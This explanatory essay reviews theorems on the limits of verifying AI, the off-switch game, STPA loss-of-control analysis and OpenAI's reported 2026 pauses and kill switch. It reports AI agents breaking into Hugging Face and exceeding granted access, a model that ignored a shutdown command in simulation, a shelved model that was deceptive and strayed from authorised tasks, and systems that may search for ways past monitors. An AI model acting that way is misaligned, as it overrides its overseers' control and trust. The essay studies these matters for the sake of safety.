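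Pérez-Acle works out how much a gatekeeper can learn by watching programs that an AI assistant has written. If a program must never open the safe, watching will eventually expose any violation, but it can never clear the program for good. If a program's published output must not depend on a secret, the gatekeeper can run it twice with different secrets and look for a difference. If the outputs differ at some point, he has found a leak, but if one run has only published less than the other, he can't tell whether it has finished or is just slow. If every customer must eventually get an answer, with no deadline, watching can neither expose a violation nor confirm that the program complies, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and the next customer might not.

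### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy offers his own proof against explicit control, in which a system carries out orders literally. Suppose someone gives such a system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Either way, the system has failed to follow an order. This differs from a merely impossible order, such as to draw a four-sided triangle, because obeying it breaks it. The sentence "This sentence is false" leads to the same kind of contradiction.

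The paradox refutes only explicit control without exceptions, because no system can literally follow every order that people can put into words. A system that interprets what people mean, for example, could treat "Disobey!" as a joke or ask for an explanation.

Yampolskiy has arguments against these other kinds of control, but no comparable proof. He considers, for instance, an AI that acts on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He objects that it would serve an improved humanity that does not exist, against the wishes of the people who do. That is a good reason not to want such a system, but it isn't a contradiction. He concludes that people can trade safety for control or the reverse, but can never be certain of having both.

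*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes a more modest claim. It describes the uncontrollability result as holding "under degenerate conditions" and points out that the same proof covers any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including a human. The proof even covers a person's control over herself. A sergeant can't make a recruit obey the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still function. The paradox therefore gives no reason to think that AI is harder to control than soldiers are.

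Brcic and Yampolskiy collect several dozen impossibility results and grade how firmly each is established. Some, such as Rice's theorem, are limits on deduction. Others arise because many theories fit the same limited experience, different causes produce identical data, goals conflict, or a calculation would take too long. The claim that people cannot interrupt an intelligent agent has been proved only under limited assumptions, and they regard it as still open. In their view, the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees.

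### Haider's five constraints

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that five constraints put this out of reach for AI that matches or exceeds human ability:

| Constraint | Haider's argument | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
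| Incompleteness | Orders such as "Disobey!" defeat themselves, much as some statements in any rich enough formal system have neither a proof nor a disproof. | A paradox about literal obedience, and an analogy with Gödel's theorem of 1931 |
| Indeterminacy | Facts do not settle what is right, and no set of rules captures morality, so nobody can program a car to choose correctly between its passengers and pedestrians. | Philosophical positions that other philosophers dispute |
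| Incorrigibility | An intelligent system need not be moral, and it may resist correction that gets in the way of its goal. | Simulations and mathematical models of particular designs |
| Unverifiability | A consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so an AI cannot prove that a more powerful successor is safe. | Löb's theorem |
| Incomputability | No algorithm can determine in every case whether a system will do harm. | The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues |

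Perhaps any one of these would rule out complete control as Haider defines it, but, as Chin and colleagues argue, nobody has absolute control of anything.

Unverifiability results also leave some kinds of checking possible. Haider imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good, and that aims to build a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, it cannot approve the successor by proving that everything the successor ever proves will be true, but it could still check each proof as the successor produces it.

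Incorrigibility matters most in practice, because it concerns whether a system will let people correct it. The evidence shows serious faults in particular designs, but does not prove that every design must have them. In one simulation that Haider cites, an AI ignored a shutdown command because its reward function gave it too little reason to comply. In a mathematical model, an AI designed to be indifferent to being shut down would make no effort to ensure that its successors could be shut down.

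Haider recommends no longer pursuing perfect containment and instead putting the money and computing power into detecting and limiting bad behaviour, while accepting a small rate of error.

### No single method for every program

The theorems of Turing and Rice establish that every checker has at least one program that it misjudges or never finishes judging. But no single program defeats every checker, because for any given program, either a checker that always outputs "safe" or one that always outputs "harmful" is right. Knowing which one is right requires a proof about that particular program.

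Proofs about particular programs often exist. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Proofs also exist for much more complicated programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

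An illustration used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since become an example of this. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting, and no algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues report that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved because nobody could prove that they ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

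*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems imply that some questions about such systems have no general method of solution, but not that these include the questions people care about.

Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable rulebook that never approves a forbidden program must leave out some permitted program about as long as the rulebook itself, so the exceptions need not be enormous. But in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that programs that defeat a checker are mostly built to do so. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI system could build such a program to get past a checker.

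### Checkers that may refuse

No checker can always reach a verdict, never approve a harmful program, and never reject a harmless one. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe can do the first two, but it will reject some harmless programs. Compilers for many programming languages work this way. They reject some programs that would have run without errors, because they cannot establish that beforehand.

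Pérez-Acle makes this precise. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program he must admit and none that he must refuse. He can treat the remaining programs as he likes, so he doesn't have to classify every program. A cautious gatekeeper would refuse the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, and little would be lost.

A checker that insisted on proof of harmlessness would reject every large trained model today, because nobody has such a proof for any of them. Critics can fairly say that a company cannot demand this proof and also sell a chatbot. But the proofs are missing because people understand these models poorly, not because the halting problem is undecidable.

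Another way around the proofs is to limit how long a program may run. If a program must stop after T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and see whether it breaks a rule, so every rule becomes decidable. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must spend nearly all T steps on some programs. Checking an agent that will work for a month might therefore take about a month, and the checker would also need to know what the agent will encounter in that time.

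### Building only machines that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is safe, and conclude that developers should not build arbitrary systems. They say developers should instead start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof of safety. In particular, they argue that every system should be guaranteed to halt.

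An ordinary neural network already meets this condition, since it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. A developer could in principle try every input and check each output, but there are too many inputs to do this in practice. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 800 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰ such messages, or nearly 10²⁴¹.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it. A second program, the judge, either approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. If a network should give a probability but produces 1.3, the judge can replace that with 1. The combined system's output then always passes the judge's test, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. Testing whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is trivial, but nobody knows how to write a program that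 recognises every harmful email.

The halting problem arises again with agents. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, that a network that always halts may run forever once a developer puts it in a loop. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also want few enough possibilities to check, and suggest about 2⁸⁰ computing steps and about 32 final states that human specialists could examine one by one. These limits seem realistic for a lift controller but not for an agent that edits software.

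Halting also does not make a program safe. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if the program inside it halts. Melo and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, not that it is aligned.

### Finite machines and machines that change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem also applies to finite, halting machines. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

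The proof again comes from the halting problem. A grid can record a program's whole run, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A logician can write a statement that a grid satisfies only if it correctly records a run that ends. Such a finite grid exists exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could confirm that no finite grid satisfies the statement would therefore confirm that the program never halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

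Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a safety property for all possible finite hardware configurations, but grants that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system. That search may be too long to finish. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so a perfect analysis exists in principle, but no computer could work through them all.

This answers a stronger claim than Melo and colleagues made. They proposed to prove things about systems that developers have deliberately constructed, not about every finite system that could exist, so a developer who allows only three configurations needs three certificates.

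The stronger part of the reply concerns systems that rewrite themselves, since nobody can list their future configurations in advance. Suppose a process of self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a program's next modification leaves its safety status unchanged. Under certain technical conditions, this too is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

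Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that a lasting certificate of safety is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but that does not follow. Suppose a program replaces its greeting with a longer one every night and changes nothing else. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a programmer can easily prove that it will never open the safe. The theorem rules out a general method for all self-modifying programs, but particular ones may still be provably safe.

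A developer can also require a system to stop after each modification and wait for a new check. Otherwise, it acts for a time under a version that nobody has approved. Gumbau Mezquita doubts that AI supervisors would solve this, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would have to be just as general, and would need a supervisor of its own. But proof-carrying code, one of the methods in the same paper, avoids much of this regress. The system must attach a proof of safety to each action it proposes, and a small, simple program checks the proof. The checker can be far less capable than the system, because verifying a proof can be much easier than finding it. However, the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated.

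Testing offers less assurance, because for any finite set of tests, however large, Gumbau Mezquita can describe a system that passes them all and misbehaves on the next input. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a real system ever behaves like this is "an empirical question".

### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe and highly capable AI is impossible for reasons that do not depend on the halting problem. The argument begins with a supposed paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well, but to teach a model those rules they would need examples covering every case, and producing those examples would require the list. This is a fair objection to perfect safety but proves little about ordinary safety, because learning is meant to extend what the examples have in common to cases they do not cover.

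Yao then makes four assumptions. AI systems are flexible enough to fit any pattern on a large set of inputs. A system counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. A higher error rate never means a lower risk. As systems grow more powerful, society tolerates less risk, until it demands an error rate close to zero. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which builds the demand for a guarantee into the definition of safety.

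Five "pillars of impossibility" follow, one of them geometric. Yao claims that, among all the ways to set a network's weights, the safe ones have zero volume, as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area, so training would almost never reach them. The proof sketch relies on the idea that some tiny change to the weights will always make a safe network unsafe, which is true at the edge of the safe region but not in its interior. If a network is safe whenever a certain weight lies between 0 and 1, a tiny change to a weight of 0.5 leaves it safe. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. That share is small but not zero, and developers do not choose weights at random.

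The computational argument is stronger. One bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but proving it safe requires showing that no bad input exists. Yao shows that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true in every case. Nobody knows a method that is fast for all such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Yao extends this result to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest error rate that a faulty system could have. If all inputs of m bits are equally likely, that rate is one in 2ᵐ. For an 800-bit message, it is about one in 10²⁴¹. If a regulator would accept one failure in a billion, a developer could check a system much more easily, with about three billion independent, realistic tests. Yao maintains that one in a billion falls within the intractable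 range for any sufficiently complex system. This seems backwards, because the range shrinks as inputs get longer.

The remaining pillars are closer to warnings than proofs:

- To learn from real examples of a one-in-a-million disaster, a developer needs more than a million samples. But she can also simulate disasters, or withhold the permissions that would make one possible.
- The rules of safe conduct supposedly contain more information than a network can store, but Yao does not measure either quantity. A related calculation, in which safe behaviour is 1 in 65,536 for four bits of input, assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe.
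- Training for capability supposedly works against safety. This may sometimes happen, but it is not a law, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often in Gray Swan's tests than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases hardly ever occur, and answers it well. Ordinary software does not look for its own weak points, but a capable AI system with the wrong goal might search for the rare situation that its developers failed to test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did search for ways round the limits of their test. A worst-case theorem shows why an average failure rate may be the wrong number to rely on, although it does not prove that such a search will succeed.

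### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

Each theorem is about a certain kind of object, and trained models fit some of them better than others:

| Result | What it requires | How well a trained model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Programs with unlimited time and memory | Poorly for one reply of limited length, which always ends. Fairly well for an agent that can write and run programs. |
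| "Disobey!" | A system that must follow every order literally | Poorly, since developers train models to refuse some orders and interpret others. |
| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | A guarantee for every possible finite system | Poorly, since a developer releases particular systems. |
| Undecidability of lasting safety | A system that rewrites itself with no effective restriction | Poorly while the weights stay fixed. Better if AI systems redesign themselves without waiting for a check. |
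| coNP-completeness | A proof that covers every input to a network | Well, but only for the hardest cases. |

CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Developers have mostly done the opposite. A coding agent routinely writes and runs programs, and it could easily run the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture. The assumption that an AI can run any program looked far-fetched in 2021, but it now holds for ordinary office software, apart from limits on time and memory. Developers can still restrict what the agent's programs may access and end them after an hour, without having to predict what the programs will do.

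Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, even though doing so is hard in the worst case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an algorithm called Reluplex to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks had 300 artificial neurons each, whereas the leading language models have billions of weights or more.

A more basic obstacle is that every proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for harm in general. Engineers can state only narrower requirements exactly, for example that an agent's software will never connect to an address outside an approved list.

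### Guarantees and low probabilities of failure

The theorems limit what can be guaranteed in every case, but they leave open a low probability of failure. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. They observe that people already open phone apps without worrying, though nobody can prove that doing so will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

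Yampolskiy rejects the comparison where humanity's survival is at stake, because in such cases "there is no such thing as partial safety". One reason to agree is that even a small yearly risk makes disaster almost certain eventually if it never falls. But disaster is not inevitable if people reduce the risk quickly enough, even if it never reaches zero. For example, if the risk began at 0.1% a year and halved every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 0.2%.

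Guarantees are conditional too. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works and that the specification describes what people want. If either assumption is false, the system can fail despite the proof.

The difference between a proof and a measured failure rate matters most when an opponent, human or artificial, searches for the one input that makes a system fail, because a proof covers that input and a measured rate may not. Proof is therefore most valuable for the small, conventional programs around a model, such as those that enforce its permissions or shut it down. For the model itself, developers mostly have to rely on measured rates.

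## Stopping, correcting and containing systems in practice

Even a shutdown program that provably works is of little use if an agent has a reason to disable it first. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so keeping people away from the switch helps it complete its task, even if it has no instinct for survival. The same is true of almost any task. Designers who want to be able to stop a system therefore need to give it an incentive to let them.

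### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a system would gain in this way. In their model, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person in charge, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action to her and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for her but is unsure what that is.

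Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0. Its choices then have these expected values:

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a judge who is always right | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Wait for a judge who errs 30% of the time | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7 |

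Waiting for the perfect judge is worth 2 more on average than acting, because she prevents the one outcome in ten in which she would lose 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for someone who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The gain comes from what the person's choice reveals about the action. Lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one, so a robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to it.

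The judge who errs 30% of the time is worse than no judge, mainly because she blocks so many good actions. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only when e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

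The surer the robot is that acting will turn out well, the more accurate a judge must be for the robot to wait. If it put the chance of a bad outcome at 1% instead of 10%, acting would be worth 9.7, and it would wait only for a judge who erred less than about 2% of the time. An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. Higher stakes make the robot more willing to wait. If the bad outcome were −80 and its probability still 10%, the robot would wait for any judge who erred less than about 47% of the time.

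People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula that allows for this. With one setting, the judge wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2% of the time, and waiting is worth 7.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

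A robot with very little information about what people want will propose poor actions, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from these poor actions grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. This is a drawback for agents, which people use largely because they can do so many things.

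### What the game assumes

The robot in the game has the right goal and is unsure only of the details. Developers can't be confident that training has given a model such a goal. An agent that wanted to pass a test, whatever its user thought of the method, would gain nothing by waiting for her judgement.

The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the robot's plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, and the robot may do better to avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an agent may know that an odd-looking command is harmless but expect its supervisor, who does not know this, to stop it. The supervisor's ignorance then has the same effect as a high error rate. This problem will probably get worse as agents come to know more about their work than their supervisors do.

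Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their model: the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The model also covers a single decision, not weeks of work. It is a good argument for building systems that are suitably unsure of their goals, but it can't be used to predict what a trained language model will do, because nobody sets a language model's goals and beliefs directly.

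### Accidents as failures of a control loop

An agent that doesn't interfere with its off switch can still cause an accident if nobody notices the problem, decides what to do and acts in time. Safety engineers can look for weak points in this process using the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Under STAMP, an accident happens when a system leaves its safe limits because the people or devices that should keep it there have lost control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this model and its method of analysis, STPA, to AI.

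The analyst begins by listing the losses she wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. She then draws the control loop. A controller, such as a human supervisor, acts on the system through actuators, such as a stop command, and learns about it through sensors, such as a monitoring program. Next, she asks how each control action could be unsafe. Applied to the command that stops an agent, the four possibilities in STPA are roughly these:

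- the supervisor does not stop the agent when she needs to;
- she stops it when she should not, perhaps halfway through a repair;
- she stops it too late;
- she stops it for too short a time and restarts it before anyone has fixed the fault.

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an AI system has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. The supervisor wrongly believes it has the intended goals, so she may see no reason to use her kill switch, and the system may not comply if she does.

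STPA allows for accidents in which every component works as designed, for example because the control loop as a whole is too slow for the system it controls. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to avoid, because an AI system can work much faster than the people in charge of it.

They also point out that people sometimes control things more capable than themselves, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands. They accept that AI differs from an organisation in its speed and in how far deception could spread. Their detailed analysis covers only a simple loop with a human controller, and leaves out cooperating agents and systems that improve themselves. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far beyond today's. If nobody can draw a workable loop for a planned system, that could at least persuade its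 designers not to build it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI reported that after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced that the company had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

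Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. It did so partly because of the break-in and partly because it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Forlini, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing at that level.

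The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and product work continued, but OpenAI still reports great cost and delays to its research. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. Before July, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

OpenAI also introduced a time limit. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule is useful because staff don't have to prove that anything has gone wrong before they stop the activity.

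About a month later, on 20 September, a research agent gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to examine it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safety measures. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

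In STPA's terms, the sensor worked well but the control action came late. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, the staff exceeded it by about two hours. They did stop the agent, and they noticed it much sooner than the company had noticed the agents in July.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since presented a faster switch, a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether the job still has permission and refuse the request if it does not. The servers temporarily store earlier permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that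 OpenAI is trying to remove.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it. An ordinary off switch lacks this safeguard, so the machine keeps running if the switch breaks. An agent that disabled Control Room would only stop itself. The halt also works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in her program.

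The new switch would have saved nearly all the time the staff spent trying to stop the job on 20 September, but hardly any of the time they spent deciding what to do. It is unclear how they divided those two and a half hours.

Many agents working at once can also do a lot in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Together, they would do about 97 hours of work in that time. Halting a model's output also does not recall an email the agent has sent, and may not end a program it has started on somebody else's computer. Control Room covers only research inside OpenAI, which has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services. No such switch could stop a copy of a model running on computers the company does not control.

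The switch is therefore one of several safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The others are training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour, because a completely isolated model could not do the work.

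Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. If four safeguards each independently missed one dangerous action in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But a capable agent could undermine that independence by choosing an action that several of them were likely to miss.

### Safety cases and a shelved model

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It wants to eventually base these decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a well-organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could make such a case without showing that people fully control the system. For an agent, the developer might argue that certain failures are rare, that monitors would catch most of them and that the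 rest would do little damage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI cannot yet meet this standard, but having it is still better than having none, provided the company actually stops a run when the argument for its safety is weak.

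Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues what its developers want. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's tests. This suggests that developers can correct such a fault, although cheating is not the same as deception, and Gray Swan's tests do not include the shelved model.

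Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their doubts deserve weight. But Axios did not report how many they are or how often the models failed. A model can also be too dangerous to release even though its developer can stop it, because the developer can watch its own staff much more closely than millions of customers. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe either. Monitoring may not be enough to make it safe, since the UK AI Security Institute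 reported in December that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Normal technology or control inversion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can keep control of it without a scientific breakthrough or drastic policies. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to grant a system, and businesses usually test a technology on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the permissions it needs. They also think companies have a commercial reason to avoid systems they can't control.

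OpenAI's remedies are mostly of this kind. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test and obtained power that nobody had meant to grant; they had not earned trust through years of unimportant tasks. Cautious customers could not have prevented the attack, because it happened before there was a product to buy.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, expects nearly the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The title of his *Control Inversion* (2025) refers, in Barrett and colleagues' summary, to AI coming to control the people who were supposed to control it. For Aguirre, meaningful control includes the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people could not do all this with a superintelligence. It would be a faster and more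 capable opponent if its goals conflicted with theirs, and even if their goals matched, it would think too quickly and in too much depth for them to supervise it in any real sense. Competition would also press companies and countries to delegate more to it and neglect the safeguards.

OpenAI's own figures illustrate the argument about speed. To a system that worked fifty times as fast as a person, a delay of 35 seconds would be like half an hour, and two and a half hours would be like more than five days. But speed alone does not make a system impossible to switch off, since people can already unplug computers that do arithmetic millions of times faster than they can. Aguirre's argument also requires that the system would use the time to prevent people from stopping it, which depends on its goals and on what it can access.

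The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both think much depends on how much power people hand over to AI. They disagree about whether competition will make companies careful or careless. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs to regain control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after it had run agents with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that those agents were "operating with reduced safeguards" for the test.

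### How far the record of 2026 reaches

In these cases, OpenAI's staff could not reliably direct their agents but regained control of them, and the company then corrected some of the weaknesses. This is reasonable evidence that people can usually stop a present-day agent running on its developer's own computers once they know they need to.

"Usually" is hard to quantify. If OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times, roughly the number that California's Attorney General alleges, and staff regained control every time, the chance of failing to regain it in the next similar case could still be almost 4% by the 3/n rule. This estimate assumes that the cases were independent, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed, where control was probably weakest.

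Stronger systems raise a different difficulty because they would differ from the systems on which the record is based. A chess player who has won a hundred games against club players has learned little about her chances against a grandmaster. A system that was better at predicting its supervisors might behave well whenever they could stop it, so its record would look excellent until they could not. Stronger systems may still be controllable, since developers may also get better monitors, some of them built on the same advances, and can choose what a system is allowed to access. Past results cannot show whether the systems or the means of controlling them will improve faster.

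OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AI systems that can design their own successors with little human help. If they succeed, experience with past systems will be an even weaker guide to controlling the next one, and many safety experts fear that control will not keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged limits to what it knows about doing this safely.

### Limits that rise with the safeguards

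One response is to let systems become more capable only in steps and require evidence of control at each step. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

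Altman and Brockman's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They agree with Aguirre on this point, and add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. Like the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, they make control a condition of going further. But they would let development continue below the current limit, and they expect to keep building smarter AI.

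Such limits require a measure of capability that rival companies accept. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower being better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

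Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its agents more capable, while relying more heavily on training that can lead to reward hacking.

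A limit based on what agents can do would be harder to get round in this way. However, a developer can fully test an agent only after training it, when the system that the limit was supposed to prevent may already exist. Perplexity has the advantage that developers can forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs before they start a large one.
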